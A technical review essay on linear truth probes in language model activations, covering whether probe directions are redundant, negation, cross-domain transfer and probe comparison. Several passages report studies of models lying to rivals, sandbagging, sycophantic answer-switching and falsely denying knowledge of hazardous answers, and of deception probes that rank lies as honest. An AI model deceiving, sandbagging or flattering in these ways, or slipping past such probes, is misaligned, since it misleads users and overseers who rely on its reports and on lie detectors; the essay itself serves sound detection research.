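Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that it might be hard to tell which of them corresponds to the model's beliefs. Burns disagreed, writing that the twenty directions are equivalent for his purposes if they sort statements into roughly the same true and false groups. His best guess was that true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, so he would expect a large range of directions to separate them. In this report's terms, he was proposing that the twenty directions are redundant.

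Roger estimated that choosing the right direction takes at least 20 bits of information. Picking one of twenty directions takes only between four and five bits, but he found that combinations of them often work well too. If each direction can be in or out of the combination, there are 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million, and picking one takes 20 bits. He mentions the experiments on combinations only in a footnote and does not report detailed results.

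This estimate counts directions, but Burns cared about labellings. If all million combinations labelled every statement alike, we would need no bits to choose between them. Combining directions tends to average out their differences. In the 25-coordinate example, two single coordinates disagree on 27% of statements. But the sum of any ten coordinates is right 99.9% of the time, so two such sums agree on at least 99.8%. Most of the million combinations would then give almost the same labels on familiar statements, even though the individual directions do not.

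Burns thought the erasure result suggested a single truth-like feature, at least functionally, but the example shows why erasure can't determine whether there is only one. If we cut the noise from 0.5 to 0.1, each coordinate alone makes about one error in 3.5 million, so the 25 coordinates almost always agree. Removing the mean-difference direction destroys the linear signal at both noise levels, whether the coordinates agree or not.

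Alex Mennen, another commenter, had used an example of this second kind to object to Roger's claim that the data had no "intrinsic redundancy". Mennen pointed out that many coordinates can be near-copies of one quantity, and that subtracting their average will still remove that quantity. Roger replied that he meant a different kind of redundancy, in which no single removal would be enough.

The probes' accuracy doesn't show whether they found the same direction either. Two probes that are right 92% and 91% of the time could agree on as few as 83% of questions, if they never made the same mistake, or on as many as 99%.

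Some indirect evidence supports Burns's view. If the twenty probes were each about 91% accurate and made independent errors, as the coordinates do when the noise is 0.5, a suitable combination of them would make roughly one error in a billion. When a commenter asked whether an ensemble of the twenty would do better than the best of them, Roger expected little improvement. A weighted sum of linear probes is itself a linear probe, so supervised training should already have found it if it were much better. Supervised probes on UnifiedQA averaged only 89.8% accuracy in the 2022 experiments. The comparison is rough, because Roger's datasets were easier on average and supervised probes can overfit. Still, if the error rate of supervised probes on his datasets is anywhere near 10%, the twenty probes probably get many of the same questions wrong.

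This evidence covers only questions like those in the training data, and directions that agree on those questions could disagree on others. If ten of the twenty directions followed truth and ten followed common belief, whether a combination of them labeled a common misconception true or false would depend on which group had more weight.

Deciding between Burns and Roger would require comparing the labels that the twenty probes give to each statement, especially statements unlike the training data, such as common misconceptions and prompts that include somebody's opinion. If the probes agreed, Burns would be right that they are equivalent, though they could still all be following common belief. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for Roger's probes, but several later experiments measured something close to it, all with labelled data.

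In *Truth Forest*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained several nearly orthogonal probes on LLaMA-7B activations, using TruthfulQA. They compared which true answers were recognized by each of five probes at one location in the model. Less closely aligned probes generally had fewer recognized answers in common, and some answers were recognized by only one probe. This suggests that the probes were not fully redundant, even on familiar questions. But the probes also became less accurate as the researchers forced them further apart, and less accurate probes would overlap less even if they tracked the same feature.

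The differences can be much larger outside the training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Restricting the probe to about 15 of the top 100 principal components of the role-play data raised these figures to about 0.93 and 0.83. The weights still came from role-play alone, although Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples from the new tasks to choose the components. The role-play activations therefore contained directions that work better on the new tasks than the one ordinary training produced.

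The direction that ordinary training finds can depend heavily on the prompts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the system prompt used in training explained 70.6% of the variance in their scores on evaluation data, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%.

The sharpest disagreement comes from a game in Jayabahu (2026), *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to read the true bit from conversations with allies, then tested them on conversations with rivals. One probe was trained on a reference wording of the instructions and the other on the wording used in the test. Both were 100% accurate on new ally conversations with the test wording. On the same rival conversations, one probe had an AUROC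 of 0.986, while the other had 0.080, meaning it ranked the answers almost exactly backwards.

The game makes such a reversal easy because, with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same. A probe can track either one and still be perfectly accurate until the model faces a rival. Two probes can therefore agree perfectly on one kind of conversation and disagree almost completely on another. This result comes from confounding in the game, so it doesn't show that Roger's twenty directions would split in the same way.

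Two probes can have similar directions and still perform very differently. When Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for deceiving rivals, probes trained only on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, while probes trained on both kinds reached 1.000. In four models trained with such rewards, the directions of these two types of probe had a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer, above the 0.4 that Roger had considered large.

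## Do labelled true and false statements pin down one direction?

Contrast-consistent search could learn to separate "Banana" from "Shed" instead of true from false because it used no labels. Labels rule out only features that disagree with truth on the training statements, so whether they pin down one direction depends on those statements.

Marks and Tegmark chose their labelled statements so that several properties that could plausibly be mistaken for truth would each differ from it on some statements. They limited truth to the accuracy of factual statements, and kept the statements simple enough that all three sizes of LLaMA-2 they used would very probably understand them.

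| Subject | Template | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." | The same with "not" |
| Spanish words | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." | The same with "not" |
| Numbers | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." | "Smaller" in place of "larger" |
| Pairs of cities | "It is the case both that … and that …" | "Either … or …" |

They built the datasets to remove easy clues about which statements are true. For each city, they drew the false country at random, in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so statements ending in "China" are not mostly true. In the "and" statements, each part is true 71% of the time, so half of the compounds are true. They also tested on three rougher datasets from earlier work, which contain claims about companies, miscellaneous claims, and 31,960 facts of the kind found in reference books.

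### Truth and likely text

A direction that separates true from false statements might track how probable the text is rather than whether it is true. The log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for plain city statements and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words. Adding "not" changes these correlations to −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still assigns higher probability to the matching country or translation. A direction that tracked only text probability would therefore tend to misclassify the negated statements.

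Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes were accurate on the Spanish words but did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially where probability and truth are negatively correlated.

This is good evidence against the crudest version of the worry but weaker evidence against subtler versions, because the likely text consists of fragments such as the opening of a market report. A model might represent the plausibility of a factual claim along a different direction from the predictability of the next word in such a fragment.

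### Opposite, at right angles, and aligned

Marks and Tegmark plotted activations at the full stop ending each statement along their top two principal components. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups in each curated dataset. The first principal component of the city-statement activations also separated true from false statements in several other datasets, including uncurated ones.

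Other combinations of statements did not always share a direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false "larger" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller" statements, while in the largest model the two kinds shared a direction. The smallest model grouped these statements by surface details, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then roughly at right angles, and aligned in later layers.

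Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features, one that matches truth on both datasets and one that matches it on only one. For cities, their example of the second kind is "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. Suppose one number in an activation records truth, with size a, and another records association, with size c.

| Statement | True? | Closely associated? | Activation |
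|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | (a, c) |
| Paris is in Japan. | no | no | (−a, −c) |
| Paris is not in Japan. | yes | no | (a, −c) |
| Paris is not in France. | no | yes | (−a, c) |

The difference between true and false is (2a, 2c) for the plain statements and (2a, −2c) for the negated ones. The cosine similarity of these two directions, an original calculation from their account, is

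(a² − c²) / (a² + c²)

- If association is much the larger feature, this is close to −1, and the datasets separate in opposite directions.
- If the features are equally large, it is 0, and they separate at right angles.
- If truth is much the larger, it is close to 1, and they separate in the same direction.

A model that gradually strengthened its representation of truth relative to association from layer to layer would produce the whole sequence in the plots. The number statements fit the same account if the competing feature is whether the first number is bigger, because that feature matches truth in "larger" statements and is the opposite of truth in "smaller" statements.

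The account also suggests using all four statements as a remedy. The true ones then average (a, 0) and the false ones (−a, 0), so the association number cancels out and the mean-difference direction points along truth alone.

Marks and Tegmark tested this by training probes on one dataset, or on a dataset plus its opposite, and measuring accuracy on all the others. Adding the opposite statements improved accuracy. For cities, most of the gain came on negated statements about Spanish words, which could be only because the training data now included the word "not". The gain from adding "smaller" to "larger" is harder to dismiss, because the other datasets contain no comparisons of numbers. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. It is hard to think of a surface feature that would distinguish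 true from false both in statements like "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and in statements about the meaning of "silla".

Mean-difference probes trained on statements about cities and their negations transferred poorly on the largest model, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. A commenter on *How well do truth probes generalise*, a blog post that tested probes on the same datasets, reported that probes had never transferred well between the "or" statements and the others.

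A possible reason is the way the "or" statements were built. Each part is true 29% of the time, so about 83% of the true "or" statements contain one false part. A direction that measured how accurate the parts are would give middling scores both to these statements and to the false "and" statements, most of which also have one true and one false part.

### Two directions from the same clean data

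Labelled probes can differ even without confounding. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which no other feature correlates with truth, yet logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, doesn't return the direction along which truth varies.

Suppose a model adds (2, 0) to an activation when a statement is true and subtracts it when the statement is false. It also adds (1, 1) when the statement is about Europe and subtracts it otherwise. Half of the statements about Europe are true, and so are half of the others.

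| Statement | Activation | Projection onto (1, 0) | Projection onto (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, Europe | (3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| True, elsewhere | (1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| False, Europe | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1.41 |
| False, elsewhere | (−3, −1) | −3 | −1.41 |

The mean-difference direction is (1, 0), which is how truth changes an activation. Both (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71) separate the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but the gap between the lowest true score and the highest false one is 2 along the first direction and 2.83 along the second. On data that a linear probe can separate perfectly, logistic regression converges to the direction with the widest gap. Here that direction is 45 degrees from (1, 0), because it uses the activation's second number to subtract Europe's contribution to the first.

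Marks and Tegmark prove a more general version. If true and false activations each follow a bell curve with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together within each group, the logistic regression direction is proportional to

Σ⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average true and false activations. The two methods agree if activations vary equally in every direction, and in general they don't.

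Schouten and Bloem describe the same split as one between a direction for classifying activations and a direction for moving them. Classifying a statement requires the weighted sum that best separates true from false, while turning a false statement's activation into a true one's requires the vector that truth itself contributes. These directions coincide only if the other features lie at right angles to truth, so even a model with one perfectly clean truth feature could have two directions that each suit a different purpose. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate on new datasets, though Marks and Tegmark found that adding the mean-difference direction to activations usually changed a model's answers more.

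The mean-difference direction also has a weakness, because it follows any correlation in the data. If 75% of the true statements and 25% of the false ones in the example were about Europe, it would become (5, 1), about 11 degrees off. The widest-gap direction would not change, since the four possible activations would be the same.

### A plane instead of a line

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had failed on negated statements, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to explain why. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional plane. One direction in it, which they call general, separates true from false whether or not a statement is negated. The other separates them too, but reverses when the statement contains "not". In symbols, an activation is roughly

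h ≈ m + t·g + t·p·f

where m is an average, t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction is g and the flipping one is f. Plain statements separate along g + f and negated ones along g − f, so a probe trained only on plain statements learns a mixture that can fail badly on the others.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, reproduced this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. A direction fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain facts but 0.079 on negated ones, so its ranking of true and false statements almost completely reversed. Vicidomini then added the plain and negated directions to get the general direction, which had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated facts.

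The plain and negated directions had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If true and false statements are equally far apart in both kinds, the formula for "close association" implies that the flipping feature is about one and a half times as large as the general one. A search for the largest difference between true and false statements should then find the flipping feature. When Vicidomini took the differences within true-false pairs of both kinds, without marking which pairs were negated, the leading direction had a similarity of 0.959 with the flipping direction and 0.157 with the general one.

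Any two directions lie in a common plane, so finding one direction for plain statements and another for negated statements guarantees a plane that contains both, whatever the data. The empirical finding is that much the same plane works for many topics and models, and that the general direction in it is strong enough to be useful. *Truth is Universal* reports the pattern in versions of Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. A classifier built on the two directions was 94% accurate on simple statements. It was 95% accurate on 52 scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct itself produced the lies, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

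The earlier probes failed on negation because they had learned a mixture of directions. Their failure is not evidence against a general direction, and training on both affirmative and negated statements is usually enough to find one.

The four Paris statements don't settle what either direction represents. On all four, the flipping direction has the same signs as "close association" and as whether the claim would be true without the word "not". Schouten and Bloem interpret a direction they found in Llama-2 as representing the truth of the un-negated claim. It was one of three directions at right angles, and the other two represented truth and the presence of negation. City statements can't separate the truth of the un-negated claim from close association, but "Sydney is the capital of Australia" could, because Sydney and Australia are closely associated and the claim is false.

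The general direction might also be a mixture of features that together match truth on the data used so far but not on other data, such as French text. A commenter raised this possibility under a summary of *Truth is Universal*. Bürger agreed that nobody can rule it out without testing every possible change in the data, but noted that the direction had still worked after changes including new topics, new types of statement and different punctuation.

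Properties other than negation may also change the direction. Vicidomini compared a single direction, taken from true-false pairs, with a full linear probe on the same small model. The comparison used 45 familiar facts, data from CounterFact (the source of Marks and Tegmark's reference-book facts), and a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA.

| AUROC | Single direction | Full linear probe |
|---|---|---|
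| Familiar facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Vicidomini interprets the results to mean that truth points in somewhat different directions for different material, so one direction fitted to a mixture is a compromise between them. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include TruthfulQA alone, and a single direction might do badly on its trick questions even without mixing. A full linear probe also uses only one direction, so the large gap in the bottom row shows that the most prominent difference is a poor choice of direction there, not that every single direction would be.

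### Statements that are neither true nor false

Every probe so far divides statements into true and false, with no third category for statements the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added such statements by inventing names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They did the same for medicines and dictionary definitions, and tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

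Standard true-false probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even with an added statistical step that allowed them to return no label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained three probes, each to separate one class from the other two. Their method uses every token in a statement instead of only the last. It identifies the tokens that best distinguish the class, keeps only those from the part that completes the claim ("Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia"), and trains a final probe on them.

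Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the probes for "true" and "false" did not point in exactly opposite directions, which they would if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line. They measured this with effective rank, which is 1 for two directions on a single line and 2 for two equally strong directions at right angles. It averaged 1.93 for their method and 1.73 for a simpler one. They conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically, and that a further signal marks statements that are neither.

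The evidence is stronger for the further signal than for asymmetry. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, −1), in equal numbers. The first coordinate represents truth and the second represents whether the model recognizes the names, so true and false statements are exact mirror images. A mean-difference probe for "true" against everything else points along (1.5, 1), and one for "false" points along (−1.5, 1). Their cosine similarity is −0.38, far from −1, because both probes are also fitted to exclude the invented statements. The result could therefore come from adding a class that lies off the line between true and false, without any asymmetry between the two.

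The added signal may also reflect unfamiliar names rather than truth. A model could easily detect that "Staakess" is unfamiliar without representing that the statement lacks a truth value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are stand-ins that researchers still need to check against real cases of ignorance or ambiguity.

They also object to reading activations only over the final full stop, since the model may not carry everything it has computed that far. But activations over the last word can reflect the word itself as well as the statement's truth. Vicidomini found that the gap between a full probe and the single direction shrank from 0.094 to 0.016 on average when the sentences had no full stop, which would make truth look almost one-dimensional. The single direction also did slightly better than chance on the raw input vectors, before the model had computed anything,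 so it was partly detecting the words. Marks and Tegmark similarly found that activations over the last word sometimes grouped by the word, with all the statements ending in "China" together.

### Changing what counts as true

A researcher who trains a probe to separate "true" from "everything else" has to decide where fiction and unknown cases belong. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how much this decision matters. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then relabelled some of the others as true, retrained the probe, and checked how its classifications changed. The relabelled statements included some with invented names and some from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean."

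*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* reports that relabelling the invented statements flipped up to 40% of the truth judgements in the worst domain, word definitions, while relabelling the fictional ones flipped at most 8.2%. The revised version, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, covers 21 models and gives much smaller figures for probes. The median share of real true statements that lost their "true" label, taken across models, was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for definitions. These figures are medians and the earlier ones were maxima, so they don't necessarily conflict, but the medians give a better idea of what usually happens.

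The same paper also reports a matching change in prompts, which put 100 of the invented or fictional statements before a question about a true one and had a far larger effect. With invented statements about cities, the median model stopped classifying about half of the true statements as true, compared with 27% with fictional ones.

The small changes in the probes show that they label nearly all the real true statements alike, but not that the truth direction is stable. The original probe is trained to score statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" low, and the retrained one is trained to score them high. If training succeeds in both cases, the probes have different weights and disagree about every such statement. Probes can therefore agree on real facts and still differ widely in what else they group with them, depending on how the researcher labels the training statements.

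### Truth and common belief

Marks and Tegmark concede that their statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". The statements also cannot separate truth from what educated people believe, because Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose simple, uncontroversial facts.

Adding negated statements cancels the correlation between close association and truth, because that correlation reverses when "not" appears. It doesn't help separate truth from common belief, because people who believe that Paris is in France also reject the claim that it isn't.

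The rougher test sets provide a little more evidence. Human raters labelled the miscellaneous claims, and Marks and Tegmark kept only those on which the raters agreed, so these labels reflect shared opinion. Obscure facts are more informative, such as the statement in CounterFact that Olaus Rudbeck, a seventeenth-century scholar, spoke Swedish. Few people have any opinion about this, so a direction that classified such statements correctly would probably not be tracking what most people believe, though it could still be tracking what appears in reference works. The training data would need many correctly labelled misconceptions to separate truth from common belief, as negated statements separate it from association.

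## Does the same direction work across subjects, layers, instructions and kinds of lie?

Marks and Tegmark found that directions learned from number comparisons also worked on Spanish vocabulary, but they used only short, plain factual statements. Other researchers have since trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on another, using exam questions, arithmetic, fiction and lies told under pressure. They disagree about whether one direction can work for all of these.

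### Two studies that disagree

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on simple statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They first checked that the probes relied on something the model had learned. On Llama-3.1-8B, all four had an AUROC of 1.0 on new statements about animals, but this fell to between 0.50 and 0.58 when the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers.

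The probes also worked on "and" and "or" statements, multiple-choice exam questions and trivia. On the exam questions, they generally did better than probes trained on exam questions. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B answered each trivia question 20 times, and 55% of its answers were right. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, of which 64% were right. By these figures, the probe kept about 93% of the right answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

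Bao and colleagues found that weaker models lacked a consistent direction. They trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones about the same subject. The probes failed on all six subjects in Llama-2-7B but worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a lenient threshold, since 0.5 is chance level.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and maths. For each set, they labelled a model's own answers as correct or incorrect and trained a probe on them. The probes transferred well between general-knowledge sets and poorly between most others. A probe trained on six sets did not work well on the seventh. No weighted combination of the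 six separate directions worked well either, even when the researchers chose the weights using labels from the seventh set.

The two studies' results differ partly because they used probes for different tasks. Bao and colleagues mostly tested probes on text the model hadn't written. A probe for whether a model's own answers are correct might use clues such as how obscure the question is, which would differ between trivia and arithmetic. But this can't explain the whole disagreement, since the trivia test also used the model's own answers.

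Calling the directions "orthogonal" also overstates the result. Azizian and colleagues describe directions as nearly orthogonal when their cosine similarity is below 0.5. Their main model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers also trained sparse probes, which use only a few of the numbers in an activation, and found that probes for different tasks mostly used different numbers. This is weak evidence of separate truth features, because if 25 numbers all carried the same information, two sparse probes could use different ones and both still work on every task.

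### Five types of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides are partly right. They propose that some directions in a model's activations separate true from false in every domain, some in several domains, and some in only one. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using five types of truth.

| Type | True | False |
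|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France. | Berlin is the capital of France. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an action is wrong | An incorrect verdict |

They also built a dataset of sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. They first asked the model science and maths questions and recorded its answers. Then they asked again, adding a short biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer, and as honest if the expert favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model switched answers on about 8.5% of questions.

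In the other new dataset, called expectation-inverted, the model is told to pretend to be a dishonest person and is then given true and false statements. The user expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as a lie.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each one as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes did not find it.

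The expectation-inverted data conflict with this reading. A direction that tracked literal truth would score close to 0 on them, because the true statements are labelled "lie". The joint probe has to rate "Paris is the capital of France" as honest after an ordinary request and as dishonest after a request to play a dishonest person. It therefore can't be tracking literal truth, but it might be tracking whether the statement complies with the prompt.

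The sycophancy labels are also debatable. A model that isn't sure of its answer might reasonably defer to a professor, and switching would then be a change of mind, not a lie. Ying and colleagues repeated the test using only questions on which the model had been fairly confident, and then only those it had originally answered correctly, and got similar results. These filters make honest changes of mind less likely but can't rule them out, since even a confident person may defer to an expert.

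### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a general direction

A probe uses whatever feature best separates the classes in its training data, and that feature may be useless in another dataset. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers that behave as follows.

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 1 if true, −1 if false | 3 if true, −3 if false |
| Sycophantic answers | 1 if true, −1 if false | Bell-curve noise with average 0 and standard deviation 3 |

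The mean-difference direction for plain facts is proportional to (1, 3). If we use it to score sycophantic answers, the true and false averages differ by 2 because of the first number, while the second number adds noise with a standard deviation of 9. The AUROC is 0.56, barely better than chance, even though the direction (1, 0) separates true from false perfectly in both datasets. Logistic regression on the two datasets together would end up close to (1, 0), because any sizeable weight on the second number would misclassify some of the sycophantic answers.

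Two probes can therefore transfer poorly to each other's domains even when a single direction works in both. Azizian and colleagues' results are another example, since one probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes.

A direction that works in every subject doesn't have to correspond to a single feature. Suppose activations consist of three numbers. The first is 1 for true statements about geography, −1 for false ones, and 0 for other subjects. The second does the same for arithmetic, and the third for fiction. The direction (1, 1, 1) perfectly separates true statements from false ones in all three subjects, although the model has three separate features and no shared one. Azizian and colleagues favour this kind of explanation because the sum of their separate probes worked about as well as a single probe trained jointly. Ying and colleagues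 also consider it possible, partly because their general direction was worse at steering the model's answers.

The two explanations predict different results on a fourth subject, such as chemistry. A general feature should work there without further training, whereas the sum of three specialised features should do no better than chance if a separate feature represents truth in chemistry.

### Measuring whether two probes agree

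Researchers usually compare probes by the angle between their directions. This can mislead, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. Ying and colleagues estimate that the activations they studied have fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Two probes may differ greatly in the remaining dimensions with little effect on their scores.

Their alternative is Mahalanobis cosine similarity, a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data. For probe weights u and v it is

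cosΣ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

where the covariance matrix Σ records how much each number in the activations varies and how the numbers vary together. The result is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). The two numbers in the activations are uncorrelated, and the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 0.01.

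- The ordinary cosine is (1 − 100) / 101, or −0.98, so the probes appear to be almost exact opposites.
- The weighted cosine is (1 − 0.01) / (1 + 0.01), or 0.98, so their scores are almost identical.

The weighted version matches how the probes behave. The second number hardly varies, so even a weight of 10 changes a score by only about 0.1. Trained probes can have weights like these, because logistic regression may put a large weight on a number that varies little if that helps separate the training data.

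Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, whether or not the probes transferred. When they fitted a straight line to predict a probe's AUROC on another domain, the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation and the weighted cosine explained 98%.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for the close fit. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false test statements, divided by the standard deviation within each group. If the scores follow bell curves and the two groups are equally large, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If true and false statements are also very well separated along the best available direction, the probe's weighted cosine with that direction is close to s/√(4 + s²).

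| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Both quantities level off at similar rates as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The pattern held in three models and for tasks unrelated to truth, such as predicting an author's gender, with an R² above 0.93 every time. It was weaker, with an R² of 0.79, when the reference was a mean-difference direction.

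The weighted cosine explains transfer but can't be used to predict it in advance, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new domain. Anyone who has such data can test the old probe on it directly.

The result undermines arguments that rely on angles alone. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. Most of the cosine similarities were below 0.17 in absolute value, and the paper concludes that the directions occupy nearly independent subspaces. These are ordinary cosines, so the probes' scores could agree much more than the angles suggest. Azizian and colleagues also used ordinary cosines, which accounted for only about 35% of the variation in how well their probes transferred. Their finding of poor transfer still stands because they measured transfer directly.

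### Directions shared by all, some or one

Ying and colleagues looked for general and specialised directions separately, using a two-stage version of iterative nullspace projection. This method, which Ravfogel and colleagues had applied to gender, repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the direction it uses. Five rounds on all the domains together gave five general directions at right angles to one another. The first was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and the others also did well across domains.

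They next removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth. (The paper's main text and appendix give different numbers of directions for these groups.) They then trained probes on one domain at a time using what remained. Most probes were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the others.

The five general directions don't show that the model has five general truth features, or even one, because many directions at right angles to each other can each pick up part of the same signal, as Roger's twenty did. Sums of specialised features could also produce five general directions.

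The specialised directions each work on only one dataset, so they may reflect quirks of those datasets. A language model wrote most of the statements and their false versions, and it may have left clues in the wording about which are true. Ying and colleagues filtered the statements by hand but acknowledge that such clues may remain.

Some evidence suggests that the differences between domains are not just accidents of probe training. Vicidomini found separate directions for different categories of fact in 14 small models and compared how the directions were arranged relative to one another. The arrangements were similar in all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correcting for noise. The input vectors, before any processing by the models, had no such arrangement. If every model was given the same statements, quirks of wording that only show up in the vectors after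 some processing could still explain part of the agreement.

In another experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, the erasure method of Belrose and colleagues, to remove all linear information about one type of truth. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, but each now transferred to some domains and failed on others. In a mathematical model fitted to these results, most of the shared information lay in directions common to three to six domains. The fitting procedure penalises a direction shared by six domains no more than one used by a single domain, so the model is biased towards finding shared directions. The uneven transfer is better evidence of partial overlap than the fitted model.

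### What post-training changed

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. Ying and colleagues compared base and assistant versions of the same models, using probes trained on every type of truth except ethical truth.

| AUROC on sycophantic lies | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

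Post-training therefore seems to move sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods. The researchers suggest that this may explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models, but the same training could produce both the geometry and the behaviour without either causing the other. The effect also depends on how the researchers train the probes. In two Qwen models, it appeared only when they penalised large probe weights more heavily.

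If the finding holds up, a probe that detects some sycophantic lies in a base model may miss more of them in the assistant built from it, which is the version people use.

### Layers, difficulty and instructions

Poulis and colleagues varied the layer, the task and the prompt separately. Most of their statements used the same facts about cities, so the harder tasks required more steps but not more knowledge.

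| Kind of task | Easiest version | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving facts | Paris is in France. | Two such claims joined by "and" |
| Counting | Exactly two of these two cities are in France. | Exactly two of these six cities are in Germany and one is in Greece. |
| Arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52 | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from the early or middle layers, but probes for arithmetic and for counting among more than two cities performed best in much later layers, so no single layer suits every task.

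The two-dimensional plane found by Bürger and colleagues also depends on the layer. At layer 7, the direction that reverses when a statement contains "not" explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, while the general direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction dominated and the reversing direction's share shrank. The model may therefore represent truth in this plane only at one stage of its processing.

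Layers can matter even more for lies. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. They tested the probes on cases where the model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, though it had been shown to know it. The probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.109, so it ranked lies as more honest than honest answers about 89% of the time. The probe at layer 40, trained in the same way, had an AUROC of 0.936.

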